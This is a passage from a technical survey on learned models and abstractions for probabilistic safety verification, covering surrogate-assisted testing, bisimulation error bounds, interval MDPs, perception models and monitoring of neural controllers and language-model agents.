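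Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, use a learned model in a way that makes its omissions less harmful. They studied nine neural-network controllers for three simulated systems: adaptive cruise control, engine fuel control and a chemical reactor. For each controller, they recorded 20,000 random traces and compressed each situation to three numbers. They then divided the range of each number into ten intervals and learned an MDP over the resulting cells. In a further step, they split cells that mixed safe and unsafe situations.

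Mosaic's failure search simulates every candidate input in full, whatever the MDP predicts. It uses the MDP only to choose which candidates to keep for a closer search nearby, namely those with a predicted probability above 80% of reaching an unsafe state within ten steps. If the MDP wrongly predicts that a candidate is safe, the search can therefore turn away from a region likely to contain failures. The threshold suits failures that are likely once the system enters a dangerous region. The search never marks a region for closer attention if the MDP predicts a 5% risk there.

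Xie and colleagues compared Mosaic with random sampling, Breach and a version of Mosaic that picks candidates at random instead of using the MDP. They gave each method 30 attempts at each of 16 search problems, and Mosaic did best on 13. On three of the cruise-control problems, Breach found nothing, while Mosaic succeeded in 4, 14 and 11 attempts. On the first of these three, the version without the MDP succeeded in 9 attempts to the full method's 4, so the model's guidance can also make the search less successful.

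The researchers tested the MDPs themselves by checking whether each situation in 1,000 new traces matched the safe or unsafe label of its cell. On average, 92.2% of situations matched, and 86.0% did for cruise control. These figures don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. If one situation in a thousand were unsafe, a model that labelled everything safe would score 99.9%.

Xie and colleagues also used the MDPs to monitor the controllers as they ran. The monitor checked the risk every five seconds and switched to a conventional controller if the risk was too high. During operation there is no time to replay a predicted failure to check whether it is real, so a monitor also acts on false alarms. For one cruise controller, the share of time spent in a safe condition rose from 51% to 98%, while the share in which the car held its target speed fell from 91% to 64%. For both fuel controllers,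 safety fell by about nine percentage points because the conventional controller was less safe than the neural networks it replaced.

### A surrogate that misses one kind of failure

Many testers use a surrogate as a filter, simulating only the cases it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 driving scenarios are unsafe. The car brakes too late behind a slow vehicle in 90 of them, and low sun blinds its camera in the other ten. The surrogate flags 200 scenarios.

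| | Scenarios | Late braking | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 90 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 0 | 10 |

The surrogate classifies 98.8% of all scenarios correctly and flags 90% of the unsafe ones (its recall). Simulating the flagged scenarios shows that 90 are real failures and 110 are false alarms, but it can't find any low-sun failures, because the surrogate doesn't flag them. The analyst can't calculate the recall from these results, because they don't include the ten failures that the surrogate missed.

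Refinement does not help the surrogate find the ten failures that don't involve late braking. Retraining on the 110 false alarms teaches it which harmless scenarios resemble late braking, so it could eventually flag all 90 late-braking failures and nothing else, and still miss the other ten.

The analyst can look for missed failures by simulating some of the unflagged scenarios, chosen at random. With 500 of the 9,800, the chance of including at least one of the ten is about

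1 − (1 − 500/9,800)^10 = 41%.

A 95% chance of finding at least one low-sun failure would take about 2,540 simulations, more than twelve times as many as the surrogate flagged. But a single one in the sample would show the analyst that such failures exist, and retraining the surrogate on it might help it flag others like it.

If all 500 sampled scenarios turn out safe, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most about 57 of the unflagged scenarios are unsafe. With the 90 confirmed failures, that puts the surrogate's recall at 90/147, or 61%, at least. The analyst could not set this lower limit without the random sample.

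### Driving tests that count missed failures

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, checked cases in which a faster test had shown no failure. They tested two automated driving systems in a detailed simulator with realistic physics and in a faster, simplified one. The simplified simulator does the same job as a surrogate, although it is not a learned model.

Across 592 scenarios run in both simulators, the outcomes matched 78.5% of the time for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Most of these matches were scenarios that the driving system passed in both simulators. The simplified simulator reproduced only 11.3% of the detailed simulator's failures for one system and 25.4% for the other.

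SimFusion therefore trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario, and uses the simplified simulator only when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. Sorokin and colleagues then ran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator through the detailed one. In the detailed simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking sample and 16% of the highway sample failed. About 1,000 of the 2,458 emergency-braking tests ran only in the simplified simulator, so a 20% miss rate could mean up to 200 missed failures.

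They also compared SimFusion with searches that used one simulator throughout, and with a learned surrogate that skips the simulation when it predicts a clear pass or a clear failure. For each method, the table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search and the share of failure clusters (groups of similar failures) reached.

| Method | Emergency braking | Another car cuts in | Highway lane change |
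|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator only | 17 failures, 23% of clusters | 0 failures, 0% | 6 failures, 22% |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 failures, 60% | 129 failures, 83% | 16 failures, 77% |
| Learned surrogate | 164 failures, 11% | 88 failures, 17% | 37 failures, 55% |
| SimFusion | 247 failures, 94% | 177 failures, 100% | 44 failures, 88% |

In emergency braking, the learned surrogate found more than twice as many failures as detailed simulation alone but reached less than a fifth as many clusters. A team that counted only failures would have preferred the surrogate. In the cut-in tests, the simplified simulator ran 3,675 scenarios over six searches and found no confirmed failures, while 40% of the scenarios in the detailed searches failed. The clusters contain only failures that at least one of the methods found, so even reaching 100% of them does not mean that SimFusion found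 every kind of failure.

Surrogates also do worse on cases unlike their training data. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive around a track. Their surrogate predicts an episode step by step and estimates whether it would end in failure. On parking tasks like those in its training data, it rated a random failing case as more likely to fail than a random passing one 82% of the time. For parking slots absent from that data, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

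The surrogate was still useful for finding failures. Of every 50 cases that the best searches proposed, 12 to 22 were confirmed failures missing from the training log. For parking, the best search found 14.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for random sampling. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reports a similar gain for drones, where the share of critical test cases rose from about 10% to 42%. It also reports a similar weakness, since the predictions carried over poorly to missions with different flight paths.

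Even the recorded passes can be wrong. Xu and colleagues took their labels from logs of the agents' training, and the agents kept changing after each episode. When the researchers reran 5,162 of the recorded driving tracks with the finished agent, 227 recorded failures passed and 291 recorded passes failed. A surrogate trained on the old labels learns to treat those 291 tracks as safe.

### Failures that no log shows

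TriCEGAR, which Koohestani and colleagues published in January 2026, is designed to bring counterexample-guided refinement to language-model agents. It defines states with a tree of yes-or-no questions about recorded variables, such as whether the agent has written any files. Each branch uses the question that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. If the agent's next step is a database command whether the database is a test copy or live, asking which one it is doesn't improve the prediction, so the tree may treat them as the same state.

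The planned refinement compares each counterexample with the log instead of running the agent again. If no recorded trace supports one of its steps, TriCEGAR labels the counterexample "unsupported-by-log" and splits the state responsible. This removes false alarms with little computation, but it can also remove a counterexample that shows a real danger.

Suppose that in one trace an agent's backup times out, and the agent lists the files and retries the backup. In another trace the backup succeeds, and the agent lists the files and deletes the originals. If the model has one state for "files listed", it contains a path on which the backup times out and the agent deletes the originals. No trace shows this, so the refinement would remove the path by splitting the state according to whether the backup succeeded. Yet the agent may well follow that path on a later run. Merging the two situations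 had produced a dangerous case that nobody had recorded, and an analyst could have tested it in a sandbox.

Koohestani and colleagues present their label as a way to decide where to refine and do not claim that it covers unrecorded behaviour. They also state that if a property holds in the model, all the observed traces satisfy it, but the model may lack behaviour that nobody observed. For a property such as "the agent never deletes the originals without a backup", the analyst could learn as much by checking the traces directly.

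The January prototype builds the first tree and the MDP, computes probabilities and flags unusual runs, but does not yet include the refinement. Koohestani and colleagues tested it on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary traces generated from random file operations and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. It detected runs with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. They attribute these false alarms to states that merge too much, and refinement might reduce them. The test did not measure missed failures or check whether the computed failure probabilities were correct.

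### The best and worst choice of tools

In TriCEGAR's MDP, the actions are the agent's tools. The prototype reports the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing those tools.

Suppose an agent whose tests have passed can either request a review, after which 0.1% of releases break, or publish directly, after which 20% break. The lowest failure probability is 0.001, which the agent achieves by always requesting a review. If it publishes directly half the time, its actual failure probability is about 0.1. The highest success probability adds no information, because every run ends in either success or failure, so it is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999.

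The minimum is useful for warnings, as Koohestani and colleagues propose. If even the best choice of tools leads to failure 30% of the time, the run is at high risk of failure whatever the agent does next. A claim that the agent is safe needs the maximum, which is 0.2 in this example. If the maximum is below the limit, the model satisfies the limit whichever recorded tools the agent chooses.

The maximum is also more sensitive to small samples. The prototype doesn't smooth its estimates, so it gives a tool a failure probability of 1 if the agent has used it once in some state and the release broke, and 0 if the agent has used it three times in that state without trouble. A cautious maximum should therefore use the upper end of an interval for each probability.

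TriCEGAR treats unobserved transitions as absent, so the maximum leaves out any tool that the agent is allowed to use in that state but has never used there. The analyst has to add the tool by hand with an assumed failure probability, or withdraw the agent's permission to use it in that state.

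## Bounding the gap between the model and the real system

A replay can confirm a single failure, but replays cannot show that a probability computed in the model also holds in the real system. Showing this requires a proven relation between the model and the system. Some relations guarantee that the result holds exactly, while others guarantee it to within an error that the analyst can calculate.

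### Exact relations

A model simulates a system if every step of the system has a matching step in the model. To show this, the analyst pairs each situation of the system with a model state that has the same labels, such as "unsafe". Whenever the system can move from one situation to another, the model must be able to move between the paired states.

This is the formal condition behind over-approximations such as the robot-arm model, and it is why anything that never happens in such a model also never happens in the system. It requires a complete account of what the system can do. In its basic form it leaves out probabilities, so it cannot show that a possible failure is rare.

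Bisimulation is stricter, because every step of the model must also have a matching step in the system. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) gives the definition for MDPs. Two situations are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and, for each action, the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar situations. This is lumpability with labels, actions and rewards added. A model built from such groups gives the right probability for any sequence of labels, however rare.

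Bisimilarity requires exactly equal probabilities, so two situations with failure probabilities of 0.0010 and 0.0011 are not bisimilar. No finite number of traces can show that two unknown probabilities are exactly equal.

A world model, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions, can meet this standard in theory. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) proves that a world model yields a bisimulation at the global optimum of its training objective, if the network is flexible enough to represent the true behaviour. In practice, an analyst cannot tell whether training has reached that optimum, and a model close to it can still be badly wrong about rare failures. This is because the objective minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that gives little weight to rare events. If a failure has probability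 0.001 and the model gives it 0.000001, the divergence at that step is only about 0.006.

### How errors in single steps add up

For models that are only approximately right, a bisimulation distance replaces the yes-or-no condition. It is the largest difference in value between two states for any property in a chosen family, and it is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. The properties are usually discounted so that later failures count for less. A failure after *t* steps counts as *γ*^*t* instead of 1, for some *γ* between 0 and 1.

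An analyst can rarely compute this distance directly but can bound it using the errors in single steps. The analyst measures each error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of next states. In the three-state example, the real system moves from "working" to "unsafe" with probability 0.001 and the learned chain assigns that move probability 0, so the total variation is 0.001.

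Let *V*(*s*) be the discounted failure value in the real system and *V̂*(*s*) the value in the model, with next-state probabilities *P* and *P̂*. In any state where the run has not ended,

*V*(*s*) = *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′) and *V̂*(*s*) = *γ* Σ *P̂*(*s*′) *V̂*(*s*′).

Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

*V*(*s*) − *V̂*(*s*) = *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′) [*V*(*s*′) − *V̂*(*s*′)] + *γ* Σ [*P*(*s*′) − *P̂*(*s*′)] *V̂*(*s*′).

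The first sum is an average of the errors at the next states, so it cannot exceed *D*, the largest error at any state. The second sum is at most *ε*, the largest total variation at any state, because *V̂* lies between 0 and 1. So *D* ≤ *γD* + *γε*, which gives

*D* ≤ *γε* / (1 − *γ*).

With *ε* = 0.001 and *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 0.00099/0.01 = 0.099. A model that gives a failure value of zero could therefore describe a system whose true value is almost 10%. The bound is too loose to support a claim of one failure in 10,000, which would require an *ε* of about one in a million.

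The bound is pessimistic for the three-state example, where the true discounted value is 0.0091 and the learned one is 0. Runs in that example last ten steps on average, but the bound must also cover runs that continue indefinitely. If the agent never finished and became unsafe with probability 0.001 at each step, the true value would be 0.090, close to the bound. An analyst who knows only *ε* and *γ* therefore cannot expect a much tighter bound.

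The same argument works for a model that merges several situations into one state, provided that *ε* bounds the error for every situation in that state. Bounding the average error is not enough, as the merged state in the database example shows.

Discounting can also hide late failures. With *γ* = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 917 has a discounted value below 0.0001, so a system that always fails could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Raising *γ* to 0.999 gives late failures more weight, but it also raises the multiplier *γ*/(1 − *γ*) from 99 to 999. When runs have a fixed maximum length *T*, the analyst can avoid discounting, because the error in the undiscounted failure probability is at most *Tε*. For an agent limited to 20 turns, the same claim would require an *ε* of 0.000005.

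### When the error is an average

A large system has too many situations to measure the model's error in each one, so analysts usually measure the average error over the situations that the system visits. Delgrange and colleagues call this average the local transition loss, *L*. They prove that the error in the discounted failure value, averaged over the same situations, is at most *γL*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor.

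This average can be tiny while the model is completely wrong about a danger. Suppose a model is exact except in one state, which the system visits once in a million steps. The system always fails from there, but the model gives failure a probability of zero. The total variation in that state is 1, the largest possible, but adds only 0.000001 to *L*. With *γ* = 0.99, the average error in the failure value is at most 0.000099, which looks just small enough to support a claim of one in 10,000.

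The claim would be false, because if a run lasts 200 steps on average, about one run in 5,000 reaches that state and fails, which is twice the limit. The theorem is correct, but it averages over all visited situations, whereas a safety claim usually concerns the start of a run. The start is only one step in 200, so the error there can be 200 times the average.

Bounding the error in one state requires dividing by the share of steps the system spends there. For the dangerous state, this turns 0.000099 into 99, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Delgrange and colleagues' bound for two situations merged into one state contains the same division.

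### Learning a small model with a bound attached

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains networks to compress an environment by minimising two losses, one for predicting rewards and one for predicting the next compressed state. It proves that small losses guarantee an accurate model and links this result to bisimulation. In practice, the paper mainly uses the result to improve agents that play Atari games.

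Delgrange and colleagues adapted the idea to verification. They point out that Gelada and colleagues assumed a deterministic environment when measuring the losses, and bounded the bisimulation distance only for losses over the whole state space, which analysts often cannot measure. Delgrange and colleagues' 2021 method, the variational auto-encoded MDP, allows randomness in the environment and uses local losses.

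The method starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) produced by reinforcement learning. While the policy runs, a network learns to turn each situation into a string of bits, and the strings become the states of a small MDP. The experiments used 9 to 16 bits, which give 512 to 65,536 states. Some bits hold the labels, so no state mixes situations labelled safe with situations labelled unsafe. At the same time, a second policy learns to imitate the first while seeing only the bits. The guarantee applies to this distilled policy, so it does not cover an operator who deploys the original.

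Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks. The distilled policies eventually scored about as well as the originals, and the measured transition losses mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.6. They describe these losses as upper bounds on the average bisimulation distance. But their theorem multiplies the loss by *γ*/(1 − *γ*), so the description is right only if the discount factor *γ* is at most 0.5. At 0.5, a failure five steps away counts only about 3% as much as an immediate one.

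In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) changed the training objective to include the losses that appear in the bound. Training was up to ten times faster. They then computed a discounted failure value in each learned model, with *γ* = 0.99. The table adds the bound that follows from each measured loss.

| Task | Failure checked | Model states | Transition loss | Loss × 99 | Failure value in the model |
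|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | Unsafe position or angle | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | Goal not reached | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | Goal not reached | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | Unsafe position or angle | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold) | Safe region not reached and held | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

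Every bound is far above 1, so the theorem does not limit the error in any of these failure values. In particular, it does not show that the car always reaches its goal, although the car's failure value in the model is exactly zero.

The models may be much better than these bounds suggest, because the measurement method exaggerates their loss. For each recorded step, the method takes 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the state that came next, and then averages these values. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side probability 0.5, so its measured loss is 0.5 although its true loss is zero. A perfect model of the three-state example would have a measured loss of 0.18 on steps from "working", and multiplying by 99 gives about 18. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement is sensitive to randomness and that the true loss will often be lower.

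As a further check, they ran each distilled policy in the real environment and compared its discounted reward with the model's prediction. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. This is direct evidence about average performance but only weak evidence about rare failures, which hardly affect average reward.

Sampling error also limits the method. In the 2021 experiments, the estimated loss was meant to be within 0.01 of its expected value with 99.5% confidence, which takes about 33,400 steps by the formula in the paper. That margin is multiplied by 99, so it alone adds 0.99 to the bound. A margin of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 2.2 trillion steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form assumes independent observations, so an analyst should be wary of applying it to consecutive steps of the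 same run.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) learns a distilled policy for each part of an environment, such as a room, and a planner decides how to combine them. It also states that reasoning about a distilled model gives guarantees only if the distillation comes with an error bound, a condition that all such work depends on.

### When the policy changes

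A bound on the average error depends on the policy that produced the data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which an agent almost never takes an action that leads to a harmful region. The region therefore has almost no effect on the losses, and the model gives part of it a reward of 20 when the true reward is negative. A planner that relies on the model then chooses the action that leads there every time.

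Their other example merges two situations into one state. An action earns 2 in the common situation but loses 2/*ε* in the rare one, which the agent reaches with probability *ε*. While the agent rarely takes the action, the two situations have nearly the same value, so merging them seems justified. If the agent starts taking the action whenever it is in the merged state, the rare losses outweigh the gains. The abstraction, adequate for the old policy, becomes inadequate when the agent's choices change.

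Delgrange and colleagues deal with both problems by limiting how far each update can move the policy. The new probability of an action, divided by the old one, must lie between 2 − *C* and *C*, where *C* is between 1 and 2. With *C* = 1.5, an action the agent took 1 time in 1,000 can rise to at most 1.5 times in 1,000 after one update. They prove that, within this range, improvements in the model carry over to the environment, up to an error that depends on the losses. Their algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods on 57 Atari games, though these experiments tested performance rather than safety.

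A claim about TriCEGAR's MDP would require computing the highest failure probability over all choices of tools. A small average loss under the recorded behaviour gives no assurance about that maximum, because the worst choice may be one that the agent almost never made in the traces.

### Intervals checked in the worst case

An interval MDP is an MDP with an interval for each transition probability. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool for learning such models, describes the check as a game in which an adversary picks probabilities from the intervals. If the true probabilities all lie inside their intervals, the real failure probability cannot be higher than the highest one the adversary can produce.

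For the 20 clean runs of the three-state example (about 200 moves from "working", 20 of them to "finished"), splitting a 5% chance of error equally between two exact limits gives at most 0.018 for becoming unsafe and at least 0.062 for finishing. The adversary chooses both extremes, so the highest probability of eventually becoming unsafe is

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.062) = 23%.

The true value is 1%, and counting the 20 clean runs directly gives an upper limit of 13.9%. The intervals give a weaker result than direct counting for this one property, but they can also bound other properties of the chain, including the risk of starting from a state in the middle of a run.

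Intervals also avoid the problem with averages, because a rarely visited state gets a wide interval instead of a small weight. After three visits to a state without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 63%. If no trace has reached a state, its transitions can have any probability from 0 to 1. The analyst still has to know that the state and its transitions exist. The interval describes the average over all the situations merged into a state, so the true probability for one of those situations can lie outside it.

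### Abstractions learned from physical systems

For physical systems, an assumption about the dynamics can deal with both remaining problems. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the system's next position can change relative to a change in its present position. If the bound is 1.5, two starting points one centimetre apart lead to next positions at most 1.5 centimetres apart under the same action and disturbance.

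Suppose an engineer divides a workspace into cells two centimetres wide and records a move from the centre of a cell. Every other point in the cell is within one centimetre of the centre along that dimension, so a move from any of them under the same disturbance would have ended within 1.5 centimetres of the recorded endpoint. The engineer counts the observation as a possible move to every cell within that range. This accounts for every starting point in the cell and can add transitions that nobody observed.

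*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) combines noisy observations with a Lipschitz bound to build interval MDPs with a PAC guarantee. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives theorems for linear dynamics with known coefficients but an unknown disturbance distribution, and for unknown nonlinear dynamics with a known Lipschitz bound. In the nonlinear case, the intervals for unobserved transitions start at zero because those transitions may not exist.

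These guarantees hold only with a chosen confidence, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes for stochastic systems in general. They also fail if the assumed bound is too low. For example, a robot arm's motion changes abruptly when it hits a table, so a bound estimated from free movement would be wrong at the moment of contact.

The number of cells is another limit, because each cell needs data. Dividing each of four variables into 50 intervals gives a grid of 6.25 million cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the data needed by counting transitions for individual variables instead of whole combinations. It proves, with a chosen confidence, that its probability intervals contain the real transition probabilities throughout each region, so a lower bound on the probability of success in the model also holds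 for the real system. The five test systems include a pendulum, a unicycle and a planar robot with four state variables.

Language-model agents have no obvious equivalent of a Lipschitz bound. Adding the word "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse what the agent does. An analyst who records one conversation therefore cannot assume that the agent will act similarly in similar conversations.

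### Cautious models of perception

A car's camera and object detector are also hard to describe with equations, even when the engineer understands the brakes and the motion well. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore learn only the perception part of the model from data and write the rest by hand. They study a car that must stop before an obstacle and brakes only when its detector reports one.

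They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate an exact confidence interval for the detection probability in each. The interval covers sampling error but not changes in the probability within a bin. To cover those, they fit a logistic regression curve to all the data, find how much it varies inside each bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

One experiment used an artificial detector whose true detection probability is 62% at 30 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A single bin from 30 to 40 metres has an average near 50%. With enough data, the confidence interval for that average would be too narrow to include the true values at either end of the bin.

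Smaller bins have less variation within them but contain fewer observations. The table shows this trade-off for bins centred on 35 metres, assuming 100 observations per metre, half of them detections, and 95% confidence for each bin.

| Bin width | Observations | Margin for sampling | Margin for variation inside the bin | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.245 | 0.276 |
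| 2 m | 200 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.121 |
| 0.5 m | 50 | 0.145 | 0.012 | 0.157 |

The two-metre bin gives the narrowest interval. Using more bins also makes the model slower to check and requires higher confidence in each bin, because the total chance of error is shared among them.

Cleaveland and colleagues then used a real object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 observations from 500 drives at constant speed, and ran 500 separate braking tests from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these tests, so the true crash probability was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The full method's range contained this whole interval at every bin width they tried. Without the margin for variation inside bins, the range was right only for small bins. An earlier method that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities never gave a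 range containing the true value.

These results are good evidence that both margins matter, but they come from a system that crashes two times in three, so they don't test rare failures. The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much inside each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues leave studying this assumption to future work. Glare at one distance could violate it, because a smooth curve would miss the resulting dip in detection probability.

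The proof also assumes that detection depends only on the car's present state, so earlier misses don't affect the chance of another. Suppose the interval for detection is 85% to 95% per image. The highest probability the model allows for ten misses in a row is then 0.15^10, or about six in a billion. But if low sun blinds the camera throughout one drive in 1,000, the true probability is at least 0.001, even though the observed average detection rate would still be inside the interval.

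### The cost of caution

The handwritten part of such a model has to be conservative too. A cell of distances and speeds contains many exact states, which can lead to several cells at the next step. A conservative model includes all of these as possible moves, and the checker uses the worst one. The number of combinations grows quickly, and some of the models in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) took an hour or more to check.

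They solve this by assuming that some states are always safer than others. For example, a car should be at least as safe when it is farther from the obstacle or moving more slowly. The analyst can then delete a possible move whenever another one leads to a less safe state, because the worst case should remain. This made checking about ten times faster for the braking system, and up to a hundred times faster for a controller that keeps water tanks from overflowing or running dry. They prove that the result is still conservative if the assumption holds.

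It does not always hold. In one of their counterexamples, a car that starts 13 metres from the obstacle avoids a crash with probability 0.315, but a car that starts 14 metres away avoids one with probability 0.296. The nearer car has less room to stop, but the detector works better at short range, which more than makes up for the lost distance.

Cleaveland and colleagues measured the effect on models small enough that they could try every combination of choices. The lowest safety probability for the braking system was 0.986 in the full model and 0.990 after the deletions, so the reported failure probability fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. For a water tank, the lowest safety probability rose from 0.261 to 0.303. The assumption held for 15 of the 17 pairs of braking states they compared, but the two exceptions were enough to make the result too optimistic.

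On larger models, the analyst can use sampling instead of deleting moves. The analyst randomly picks a few ways of making the choices, estimates the safety probability for each, and reports the lowest. For a car starting 160 metres away at 18 metres per second, the lowest estimate from ten random samples was 0.966 in the full model and 0.802 in the reduced model. Every choice in the reduced model is also available in the full one, so the full model's true minimum is at most about 0.80, allowing for an estimation error of 0.05. The full model's samples missed this minimum because a random series of choices rarely combines the worst ones. An analyst who relied on those samples would have reported a 3.4% failure probability when the model allows about 20%.

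## Using the model after the system or its surroundings change

Every bound so far compares a model with the system as it was when the traces were recorded. The probability of each possible run depends on the agent's language model, prompt and tools, on the tasks its users give it, and on any monitor that interrupts it. A PAC guarantee or a confidence interval applies only to that distribution of runs. When one of these factors changes, the analyst needs a reason to think that the old result still holds.

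### How much of an old result survives

A limit on the size of the change can provide that reason. Suppose that no run is more than *k* times as probable after the change as before. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that fail, so it can grow by a factor of at most *k*. In the database example, granting access in every run makes each run with access ten times as probable. The old risk was 1%, so the new risk is at most 10%, and in this example it is exactly 10%.

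This argument works when only the shares of familiar tasks or users change and the agent handles each kind of task as before. It fails for a kind of task that never occurred in the old runs, because no finite *k* covers an increase from zero.

Updating the language model or the prompt can change the agent's choices at every step, and small changes multiply. If an update multiplies no action's probability by more than 1.1, a run of 20 actions can become up to 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 times as probable. A probability limit of 1 in 10,000 then weakens to about 1 in 1,500. Delgrange and colleagues limit policy updates to keep the ratio of new to old action probabilities small. A developer who swaps one language model for another has no such limit, and can't estimate the ratio for an action that the old agent took once in a million steps.

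A new tool allows runs that were impossible before, so the old traces contain no information about them. It may also change how the agent uses its old tools. For example, an agent with a new search function might stop reading whole files before it edits them.

The model's advice can change the system too. Suppose an agent that is about to publish without a review breaks the release 20% of the time, and the traces contain 20 failures in 100 such situations. A monitor warns the agent whenever the predicted risk is above 10%. The agent usually responds by requesting a review, so the next 900 situations lead to only nine failures. If the analyst now relearns the chain from all the traces, the estimated risk is 29/1,000, or 2.9%, so the monitor stops warning the agent and the real risk returns to 20%.

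Every trace in this example is accurate, but the estimate mixes situations with and without a warning. Making "warned" part of the state separates the two. ProbGuard's warnings to the household agent would affect later traces in the same way. If a monitor stops the agent instead of warning it, the new traces don't show what would have happened next.

### Verifying a model and then testing whether it still applies

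In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check separately whether the model is safe and whether it fits a new environment. They study systems in which a neural network estimates a position from camera images and a known controller acts on the estimate. New surroundings change the estimation errors but not the controller or the physics, so only the part of the model that describes those errors needs new data. The method has three steps.

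1. **Abstraction.** Divide the possible true states into tiles, record many estimates at each tile, and calculate an exact confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. Together with the known controller and physics, these intervals form an interval MDP.
2. **Verification.** Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the intervals allow. Call it 1 − *β*.
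3. **Validation.** Record estimates in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals. Call this confidence 1 − *γ*.

The third step uses Bayesian inference to calculate a confidence for each tile. It starts with all possible error distributions equally plausible, updates their plausibility using the new observations, and draws many distributions accordingly. The confidence is the share of these draws that fall inside the intervals. Suppose the interval for "estimate too far to the right" is 10% to 30%. If 10 of 50 new estimates are too far to the right, the confidence is about 92%. If 20 of 50 are, it is about 6%.

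The result is a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − *γ*, the system behaves safely in the new environment with probability at least 1 − *β*. The inner probability concerns what happens in a run, and the outer one concerns whether the model applies at all. If both were 0.8, the analyst could count on safe behaviour with probability 0.64, because the guarantee doesn't cover the case where the model doesn't apply.

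Widening the intervals raises the outer probability and lowers the inner one. Intervals from 0 to 1 would fit every environment, but they would be too wide to use for verifying anything.

### What the experiments support

In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to come within two units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It had its own position but only noisy estimates of the target's. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and recorded 200 estimates at each. The verified probability of success ranged from 0.69 for the farthest starting position to 0.84 for the nearest.

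They then collected 1,000 runs from each of 14 environments. Four had the same noise as the original, and ten added a constant error to the estimates.

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the model is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Constant error of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Constant error of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| Constant error of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

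The confidence separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as changed only if its measured success rate was clearly below the model's range, which started at 0.58. They left out errors between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't label them conclusively, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects moderate changes, which an operator is less likely to notice unaided. Even in the unchanged environment, the confidence never exceeded 0.78, so an analyst who required 0.95 would have rejected a model that was still right.

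The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires. The theorem needs the new error probabilities to lie inside the intervals at every tile, but the experiments report the median confidence over tiles. Almost half the tiles could have a confidence of zero without lowering the median much. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few observations can make the lowest value misleadingly small.

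Even the lowest value would overstate the confidence that all the tiles fit. The method updates each tile separately, so that confidence is the product of the individual ones. For 576 tiles to reach 95% together, each would need a confidence of about 99.99%. The first step has a similar problem. As printed, its algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates at each tile but not among the tiles. It also calculates intervals only for estimates that occurred, and an estimation error with a probability of 0.3% has a 55% chance of never appearing in 200 observations.

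The verified probability also depended on tile size. In a separate comparison, it was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide and 0.9998 with tiles 0.5 units wide. The simulated agent was the same each time, so the differences came from the abstraction.

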